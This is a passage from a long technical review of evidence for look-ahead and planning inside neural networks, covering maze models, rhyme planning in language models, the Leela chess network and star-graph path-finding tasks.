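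Two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the input. In both, attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Terry then has a separate feature for each connection, while Stan combines a feature specific to the connection with a general one that is active for every connection. Stan's general feature may be why the earlier edits failed, since an edit along a single direction would have disturbed it as well.

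Spies and colleagues switched these features on and off, testing each one on 200 mazes. In one example, they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, and Terry's path went through the wall there. Switching features on was more effective than switching them off. In Stan, switching them on changed the path as intended in 35% of cases, while switching them off never worked. The removals failed because the researchers had to test them on mazes with an extra connection, which made the input longer than any Stan had been trained on. Stan could not solve those mazes even with the features left on.

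Spies and colleagues suggest that the model Terry relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Later layers may also be able to recover a deleted connection, because both of its squares are still in the input.

These experiments show that the models have an internal map of their world that causally affects their choices, which is a strong reason to doubt that they have merely memorised routes. Such a map would be useful for planning, but the experiments don't establish look-ahead, a plan or search, because the researchers edited the map rather than a route. A model that planned the whole path would respond to a new opening in the map, but so would one that chose each step using the map and the general direction of the goal.

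### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Ordinary text has no map and usually no single correct continuation, so researchers look for cases where a later word constrains the earlier ones. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finds such a word. They replaced part of the network with a more interpretable substitute, trained to have 30 million features, and traced which features led to each output. They then tested these explanations by changing the features in the original model.

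In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the rhyme features produced "jaguar", which fits the line's mention of hunger but doesn't rhyme. The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green" by injecting that word from another poem. This worked only at the line break. Across 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

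The chosen word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". In some other poems, the wording barely changed to suit the new ending. One line about a bot became "who tried to be helpful and green", which seems to have been written for a different last word.

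This is clear evidence of look-ahead, because the model represents a word it will write several words later and uses it to choose the words in between. It isn't a plan in the stricter sense, because the model represents an endpoint rather than a sequence of steps. Having two candidates active at once is a step towards search, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model works out what line each would require and compares the results. They also found these features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance or their method misses some features.

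### Whether other language models do the same

Later work on open models partly supports this finding, but the results depend on where in the text researchers intervene. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activations on lines with the second rhyme, subtracted its average on lines with the first, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at one token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

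Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with one ending in "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards rhymes with "pain", it wrote "sun and rain" instead. To test whether steering had also changed the words before the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to fill in the ending. A model given only "sun and" may well supply "rain", even without any sign that the line belongs to a poem. All the models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about equally often for steered and ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and appears in models with as few as a billion parameters.

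Their intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, which is the word the second line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's activations may make the model respond to a different word, much as editing the prompt would, so this doesn't show that the model has already prepared a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for this because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

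Ma and Rui compared the two positions directly by patching in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. With all layers patched at once, the second line switched to the new rhyme this often:

| Model | Patched at the rhyming word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Patching just five attention heads along this route switched the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer (63%). These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of poems, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be chance. Model size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since the Llama model is more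 than twice as large.

The two sets of results are compatible. In most models, the rhyme stays available and influences word choice, while a few models also store it at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Looking back at the first line whenever the rhyme becomes relevant is less demanding and can still produce a well-prepared ending.

Hanna and Ameisen traced a strategy like this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The model starts the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line end make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Steering the rhyme features changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, but the new rhyme fitted the newly written words no better than it fitted the original ones. The models prepared the sound of the ending but did not clearly prepare the sentence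 for it. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features for a particular word, such as "night", that were active just before the model wrote "in the night".

The same models give more convincing evidence of looking one word ahead. Before nouns like "accountant", only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the upcoming noun made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making those features five times stronger corrected many of the failures, including in the middle-sized models, but strengthening random features did not help.

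A related test examines whether models use a number they can calculate to choose the verb that comes before it. Some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left in a simple subtraction problem, but still wrote "there are 1 dog" instead of "there is 1 dog".

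## Testing a chess transformer for look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero learns from games it plays against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations with a Monte Carlo tree search, using a neural network with two outputs. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, and the value head predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose. The search visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or the value head predicts good results from it. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

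Sandmann and colleagues describe how these searches become training targets. The policy head learns to reproduce the share of visits that each move received, by minimising the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_a (N(a)/N) log π(a),

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a, N is the total number of visits and π(a) is the probability that the policy head gives to a. If the search visited one move 300 times out of 400, another 80 times and another 20 times, the targets are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The targets contain nothing about the continuations that the search explored. If the network represents later moves, it's because doing so helps to predict the visits to the current one.

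Reward shapes these targets, even though the training is supervised in form. The value head learns from the final results of games and its predictions guide the search, so moves that tend to lead to wins get more visits. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018) describes the process as reinforcement learning, starting from random weights and the rules of chess. T82, the network in most of the experiments below, is one step further from reward because, according to Jenner and colleagues, it learned from searches guided by an earlier model rather than from its own. Some details are unknown because its full training protocol was not public when *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used it for comparison.

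Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence about what plain imitation produces. Leela's training targets summarise a search through many positions and rate several moves at once, whereas a record of a human game gives one move per position, which may be a habit or a blunder. If a sacrifice looks bad but wins by force, it will get most of the search's visits, and a network that relies on surface features of the position will get that target wrong. A better test of plain imitation would repeat the experiments on a chess transformer that learned only from human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. It predicts the human move 57.1% of the time.

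Imitating a search isn't ideal preparation for playing without one, either. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the visit shares are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games also come from a player that can search, so when the network plays without search, it reaches different positions from those it learned on.

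### Signs of a later move

T82 has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner and colleagues studied it without the tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing with one forward pass per move and no search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The test used Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a known best line. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The knight move is pointless unless the rook move follows.

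The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, assigned more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line, or if Leela assigned less than 50% to any of them. The small network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which favours lines where the reply is obvious. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, and may not apply to its ordinary play. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. Most of the effects are weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

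Jenner and colleagues then patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In the early layers, patching the altered square itself had the largest effect. In the late layers, patching the square where the first move lands did, which is unsurprising because the policy head scores each move from the activations at its start and end squares. Around layers 10 and 11, however, the landing square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

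One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of this information back to the current decision. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest link out of 4,096 runs from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set this link to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

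They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example above, a rook head could pass on what a rook would attack from h4, although no rook is there yet. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, but left intact the link that represents the move itself. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. This experiment comes closest of all of theirs to showing that the network evaluates the consequences of a future move.

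Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_f) + c,

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h_f is the list at the landing square of the first move, U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a constant. The form imitates the way that an attention head compares two squares. The probe reached its peak accuracy of 92% after layer 12. Such a high figure is possible only because the puzzles have one clear line and Leela solves them.

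### Calculation or familiar patterns

*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that all of these findings could result from Leela recognising familiar patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook.

The post tests this on 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from real games and have exactly one winning move each. Leela found the first move in just over half of them, but it did better on deep checkmates than on shallow ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates. The value head's predictions also barely reflected whether the network had found the win. It predicted about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmate problems Leela solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% in those it failed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the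 predicted chance fell to around zero even if the policy head had chosen the winning move.

Jenner replied in the comments that the problems were probably too hard, and that Leela often got the first move right because it was a natural move to try. Jenner and colleagues had excluded such cases by discarding puzzles that the small network could solve. They had also repeated their interventions using the value head's predicted chance of winning and found broadly similar results, so on their puzzles the prediction does depend on the future move. The disagreement is smaller than the post's title suggests. Jenner expects most of Leela's weights to store knowledge and patterns, and thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength. The post accepts that look-ahead may sometimes contribute.

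If Leela uses patterns, it would help to know how general they are. A mechanism that works for different pieces, squares and distances would count as look-ahead, but a separate pattern for each combination of them hardly would.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move was much less accurate, though still better than one on a random network. The seventh move seems near the limit of what Leela represents.

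Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the size of the effect depends on this pattern. The fifth move mattered a great deal when the opponent's preceding reply was a recapture on the square the player had just moved to. It hardly mattered when the fifth move was a capture on the square the opponent had just moved to.

L12H12 responded to the same pattern of captures in moves one to three and in moves three to five. This is some evidence for a general mechanism, because a network that had memorised each combination separately would not be expected to treat the two cases alike. Other results suggest more specialised mechanisms. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in long puzzles that don't. When all three landing squares are different, no single head has a strong effect.

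To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela gave two moves a probability of about one half each. Each move had its own follow-up, and all four landing squares were different. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is partly because probabilities sum to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the total for the rest. But the result suggests that Leela represents both follow-ups in the same forward pass, and that each supports its own first move.

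A newer Leela network, BT4, also seems to handle its candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained substitutes for all of BT4's attention and feed-forward layers, with features that are easier to interpret. They removed these features one at a time to see which changed a move's probability, and called the important ones and their connections the move's reasoning pathway.

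They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-rated moves. The overlap, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% when the network clearly favoured one move and 8.39% when it had no clear preference. In the cases with a clear favourite, removing a feature had an average effect of 67.1% on later features in the same move's pathway and 1.8% on those in the other move's pathway.

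Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. The network's design probably explains part of it, since the policy head scores each move from that move's start and end squares, and most pairs of moves share no square. The overlap was highest, at 13.7%, for moves that start from the same square.

Together, these findings describe something close to search. Leela represents more than one line, the later moves affect the scores of the earlier ones, and the network plays the move with the highest score. But Cruz's experiment covers only positions with two almost equally good moves, and neither study shows that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line, as a search program does. Cruz also doesn't claim to have distinguished planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

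### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find the puzzles that T82 solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. This method applies a network's output head to its intermediate activations.

T82 needs a special version because it normalises its activations after every step. Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, both of which have the form

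h_new = Norm(2.34 · h + f(h)),

where f is the computation specific to that step. To see what the network would play after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in all later layers, kept the normalisation and applied the policy head to the result. They then had the layers play a tournament against one another. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the ratings included:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
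|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 |

Progress is slow in the middle layers and fast at the end. Move rankings in the middle layers barely correlate with the final ranking, so the network reorders the moves late instead of gradually strengthening an early ranking. Training fitted the policy head only to the last layer, so a weak result at layer 10 may mean that the head can't decode what that layer has computed.

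Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer solves it but the final output doesn't. Using Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Each puzzle had up to 15 intermediate answers, so some would be right by luck. To reduce this problem, they required the network to give each later move in the winning line a probability above 50% when shown the position before that move.

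A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, and 45.6% end in checkmate, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move, so using it to compare the two moves would almost always identify the correct one.

Look-ahead still works in these forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square matters in the middle and late layers as before, and a probe can predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the one link in L12H12 again lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one forgotten checkmate, removing it reduces the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but the correct move's probability also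 starts lower and has less room to fall. The failure usually comes late, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, just before the final feed-forward step.

To explain the change, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of move each layer favours. They took human concepts, such as king safety, from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, and calculated

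Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)],

where c is the engine's score for the concept and π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. If a layer gives 80% to a move that raises king safety by 10 and 20% to one that lowers it by 20, then Δc is 8 − 4 = 4. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

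They then steered the network away from this preference by adding a direction to its layer 13 activations that made it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved about 92.4%, up from 88.6%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Adding random directions helped far less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, although it probably explains fewer than 71.7% of them. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help even where it had never found the answer. With steering, the network solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, but 62.4% of the forgotten ones. This difference is better evidence of an override than either figure alone.

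Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in BT4, in a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Its features correctly represented that a white bishop protects the queen on h7 and that a black rook does not defend the square. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's protection onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The error seems to come from the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing that feature raised the probability to 90.6%, apparently because the network had given too much weight to defence. This is only one example, and checkmate in one requires no look-ahead, but it shows that the network can compute the relevant facts and still give the move too low a probability.

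Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training objective could have caused the forgotten puzzles, which would be possible if Leela's training search itself favored safe moves. They ran the search on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so a network that matched its targets perfectly would have solved almost all of them. Such positions are probably very rare in the training games, and preferring safety is usually right in chess. The final layer is useful overall, adding about 600 rating points.

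Miłosz and colleagues found that when a newer Leela network failed a puzzle, it ranked the winning move second 71% of the time. This fits the idea that the network often finds a solution but demotes it, though other causes could produce the same ranking.

Leela therefore meets the standard for look-ahead even on many puzzles that it gets wrong. Internal planning also requires that the plan guide the choice of move. In the forgotten puzzles, the plan affects the move's probability but does not determine which move Leela chooses.

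### Later layers and later ticks

Leela and the DRC both need several rounds of computation before they act, and Leela's successive layers partly serve the same function as the DRC's successive ticks. The plan decoded from the DRC gets closer to the agent's eventual behaviour over successive ticks. In Leela, information about a future move forms in the middle layers and reaches the square of the current move a few layers later.

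Unlike the DRC's ticks, Leela's layers don't share weights, so its last layer can specialise in a different kind of judgement from earlier layers, and no later layer can correct it. This may be why good solutions disappear at the end, but nobody has tested this by training a comparable chess network with repeated layers. Sandmann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the override comes from chess, from the way T82 normalises its activations or from something more general.

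The DRC extends its routes square by square, whereas Leela's L12H12 appears to carry information from the fifth move's square to the first in a single step. Leela's look-ahead still fades by the seventh move, while probes on the DRC predicted most box movements up to 50 steps ahead. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a Sokoban agent has no opponent and can push a box along a corridor for many steps without making a new decision.

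Leela can't pause for extra ticks, but it can get more computation from tree search. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full engine recovers the solutions to forgotten puzzles, although it needs more search than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer. People programmed this search procedure, whereas the DRC improves with extra time by continuing a computation it learned.

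## Choosing training data and targets that lead a transformer to plan

Leela learned from targets that summarised a search. Most transformers learn from simpler targets, and small changes to those targets can determine whether a network learns to look ahead. Graph problems show this most clearly because researchers can change what the network has to predict while keeping the network and the puzzle nearly the same.

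### Learning whole paths one node at a time

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the obvious way to teach a model path-finding can fail completely on very simple graphs. This method gives the model a graph, a start, a goal and the correct path, and trains it to predict each node of the path from everything before it. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes even if it would have chosen different ones, which is called teacher forcing.

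They used star graphs, in which several arms of equal length run outward from the start and never meet. The goal is the last node of one arm. The nodes have random names and the edges appear in random order, so the model can find the right arm only by following edges. Take a star with three arms:

- S → A → B → C
- S → D → E → F
- S → G → H → I

If the goal is F, the correct path is S, D, E, F. Once the model has S, it has three predictions to make:

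| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| S | D | Trace back from F to E to D |
| S, D | E | Look up the edge that leaves D |
| S, D, E | F | Look up the edge that leaves E |

Only the first prediction requires look-ahead. For the others, the revealed path already identifies the right arm, so the model just has to look up one edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that learns the lookup and guesses the first node still predicts the other two correctly in every training example. When it has to write the path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, which is the wrong end two times out of three.

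The trained models did this. On new graphs with d arms, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, despite having fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced the models to start with a random first node, they nearly always followed that node's arm to its end. A pretrained GPT-2 failed in the same way. So did Mamba, which carries a state along the sequence instead of using attention, so the failure isn't limited to transformers.

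The first node is still a target in every example, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model never learns to predict it because the signal is too sparse. To predict the first node, the model has to chain several operations, each of which finds the node before the current one. If one operation is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so a partly correct chain doesn't lower the loss. With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10⁴ = 10,000 possible chains would lower the loss. Real training doesn't try out chains one by one, so the number only illustrates why losing the guidance of the later nodes matters so much.

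In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund recorded the order in which a model learned the nodes. It learned the start first, then the goal, which is always the last node, and then the nodes in between. As the model overfitted, its accuracy on the first node after the start rose on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two changes that helped. One was to reverse the target, so that the model writes F, E, D, S. Every step is then a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The other was to replace the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but on some easier graphs they mastered the task, including the first node. On a graph with five arms,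 they learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that they were working backward from the goal. Only the placeholder model has to plan the path inside the forward pass, because the reversed model finds it one node at a time as it writes.

### Learning only the first step

If the shortcut were the whole problem, it should be enough to ask for only the first node. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tried this. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of edges from start to goal, and had it answer in one forward pass. To compare graphs with different numbers of arms k, they calculated

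skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and credited a model with a depth if it clearly beat guessing on any of them.

| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | 100,000 graphs, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 graphs | 4 |
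| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer was perfect at depth 3 with up to five arms but no better than guessing at depth 4, and using 16 or 32 layers didn't help. This agrees with the earlier failure, because a five-node path like those Bachmann and Nagarajan used has a depth of 4. Removing the shortcut therefore doesn't seem to be enough at that depth.

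When the small transformer succeeded on graphs with four or five arms, its attention moved from the goal back towards the start over successive layers. Xu and colleagues didn't test this by intervening on the network, but the pattern resembles the backward chaining that Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed in trees. The model typically learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which gives chance accuracy, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. One would expect a sudden jump if a partly correct chain brings no benefit.

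Language models fine-tuned directly on depths of six, seven or eight never beat guessing, but models fine-tuned on depth five beat it at depths of up to eight. (Xu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o managed four steps more than its training depth, which would make nine.) The models could therefore execute a strategy at depths where they could not discover it. To discover the strategy, a network has to learn a working chain of operations from final answers alone, but to execute it at a greater depth, it only has to repeat an operation it already has.

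Graph depth also limits execution. When the graphs got too deep, the models often named a node further along the correct arm instead of the first one, as if they had traced back from the goal and run out of layers before reaching the start. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. They suggest that the models looked ahead but not far enough, which a test that counted only correct answers would have missed.

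Xu and colleagues conclude that scale barely helps models discover deeper strategies. The evidence is good for the small transformer, which trained on its 100,000 graphs 500 times, but weaker for the large models. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its score of seven is a lower bound. They doubt that more data would help, because the models go from perfect scores to guessing when the depth increases by one. But learning itself happens in a sudden jump, so a run that stopped shortly before the jump would look the same. Luck also seems to affect the results, since Qwen 3 32B learned depth 5 with four or five arms but failed with two or three, which should be no harder.

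### Mixing short and long problems

The six-layer transformer that Saparov and colleagues trained to predict the next node could search up to 20 steps ahead. Its training data included problems of many depths. Saparov and colleagues measured the difficulty of a problem by its lookahead,

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|),

where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and the |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the other paths from the start that don't overlap with it. If the goal is six steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, L is 2, because two steps are enough to rule out the wrong branches.

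They compared three kinds of training data, using 883 million examples:

- **Random graphs**, in which most problems have a lookahead of one or two and longer ones are exponentially rarer.
- **Star graphs** with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
- **Balanced graphs**, built so that every lookahead up to 20 is equally common and simple heuristics don't work.

The model trained on random graphs was unreliable even at a lookahead of five, which its training data included. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. Only the model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types.

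Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the mixture of depths. A model that has learned to go back one edge from the goal already has most of what it needs to go back two. In the earlier illustration, learning four operations one at a time would take at most 4 × 10 = 40 trials instead of 10,000. But Saparov and colleagues also used far more graphs and let every position attend to every other, while Xu and colleagues' models could attend only to earlier positions.

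Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, provides a better-controlled comparison. Frydenlund trained small left-to-right transformers on whole paths with teacher forcing, and generated new graphs throughout training. The models couldn't learn the original task even with two arms and nine nodes in total. Several separate changes made small star graphs learnable:

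- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes of the path,
- choosing the target from anywhere along the arm, not just its end,
- mixing arms of different lengths,
- training on certain trees and then testing on stars.

Varying the length or the target leaves the Clever Hans shortcut fully available, but the models still learned to pick the right arm, so the shortcut can't be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same task. For instance, if the target is sometimes E instead of F, the model has one fewer edge to trace.

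The original task also became learnable when Frydenlund listed the edges of each arm from the start outward, even with edges from other arms in between. A left-to-right transformer can't send information back to earlier positions, so in a shuffled list it has to handle an edge differently depending on whether the next edge of the arm comes before or after it. Part of the failure therefore comes from how the network processes the list of edges, which has little to do with planning.

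In another experiment, the model first had to write the first and last node of every arm as pairs. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could list the first nodes and the last nodes but couldn't match them up, even though matching them involves no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that tracing an arm is the hard part and questions whether the star graph is a planning problem. That doubt seems right if planning means comparing alternatives. As in trees, only one route leads back from the goal, so a model can solve a star graph by look-ahead alone.

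None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the arms grew longer and more numerous. Saparov and colleagues had the same problem with balanced graphs, and larger models didn't solve it. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the larger models reached a plateau sooner but needed no less training to get from there to the solution. The results were similar when each edge was a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Mixing depths lets small transformers look far ahead on graphs of moderate size, but nobody has found a mixture that makes learning reliable on large ones.

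### Predicting several tokens at once

Researchers can also change the training target instead of the data. In multi-token prediction, the transformer has several output heads. At each position, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way but used only the next-token head to generate answers. Any benefit must therefore come from how training the additional heads changed the shared layers.

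On star graphs with two arms and five-node paths, models trained on the next token alone stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance. Training them to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples. Huang and colleagues then switched to binary trees, where the path forks at every node and the Clever Hans shortcut never works. Next-token training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Multi-token prediction must therefore do more than block the shortcut.

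Their explanation concerns the gradient, the signal that tells each layer how to change. Take the smallest possible star, with the paths S → A → G and S → B → H and the goal G. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by the goal and the start:

A G · S B · B H · S A · G · S

The model has to predict A. A two-layer transformer can do this by backward reasoning:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The final S receives G, and the G in the edge "A G" receives A.
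2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the G it has received, finds it in the edge "A G" and reads off the A stored there.

The first layer is the hard part to learn. At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions, so the next-token loss pushes the first layer to attend to places where the answer, A, might be. The token just before the final S is always the goal and never the answer, so training reduces attention to the preceding token, even though the solution needs more of it.

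The additional head avoids this problem because it reads the first layer's output directly. Its target is the token after next, which here is G. Since G always comes just before the final S, every example trains the first layer to copy the preceding token. Once it does this reliably, the ordinary next-token loss can train the second layer to match the two Gs.

Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified network in which they fixed some of the weights and trained the layers in turn. On longer paths, the token after next usually isn't the goal, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. But they found the same backward pattern of attention in a standard eight-layer transformer on star graphs with five arms and five-node paths, which suggests that the explanation extends beyond the simplified case.

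They also tested two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to each variable so that all the given logical conditions hold.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement is large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown, but neither result shows how the models find their answers. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a model trained this way may perform better and still rely on shortcuts that bypass the rules of its environment.

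*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combined targets several tokens ahead with additional computation. At chosen points, the model feeds its hidden state back in as an extra input several times before it produces the next token. Each of these hidden steps is trained to predict one of the coming tokens. The hidden steps can all attend to one another, so a conclusion about a later token can correct a conclusion about an earlier one. In Sudoku, for example, two digits may seem possible in the first empty cell until the model works out that one of them has to go in another cell.

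On full 9×9 Sudokus, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. A model with blank "pause" tokens in place of the hidden steps stayed at 12.5%, so extra room for computation wasn't enough by itself. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

This method falls between planning in written text and planning in a single forward pass. The model runs several times before giving an output, somewhat like a DRC with thinking steps, but writes no intermediate text. Unlike with the DRC, the designers chose what the hidden steps should represent. Finding future tokens there with a probe would therefore mostly confirm that the training had worked, and would be poor evidence of emergent planning.

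### Writing out the search

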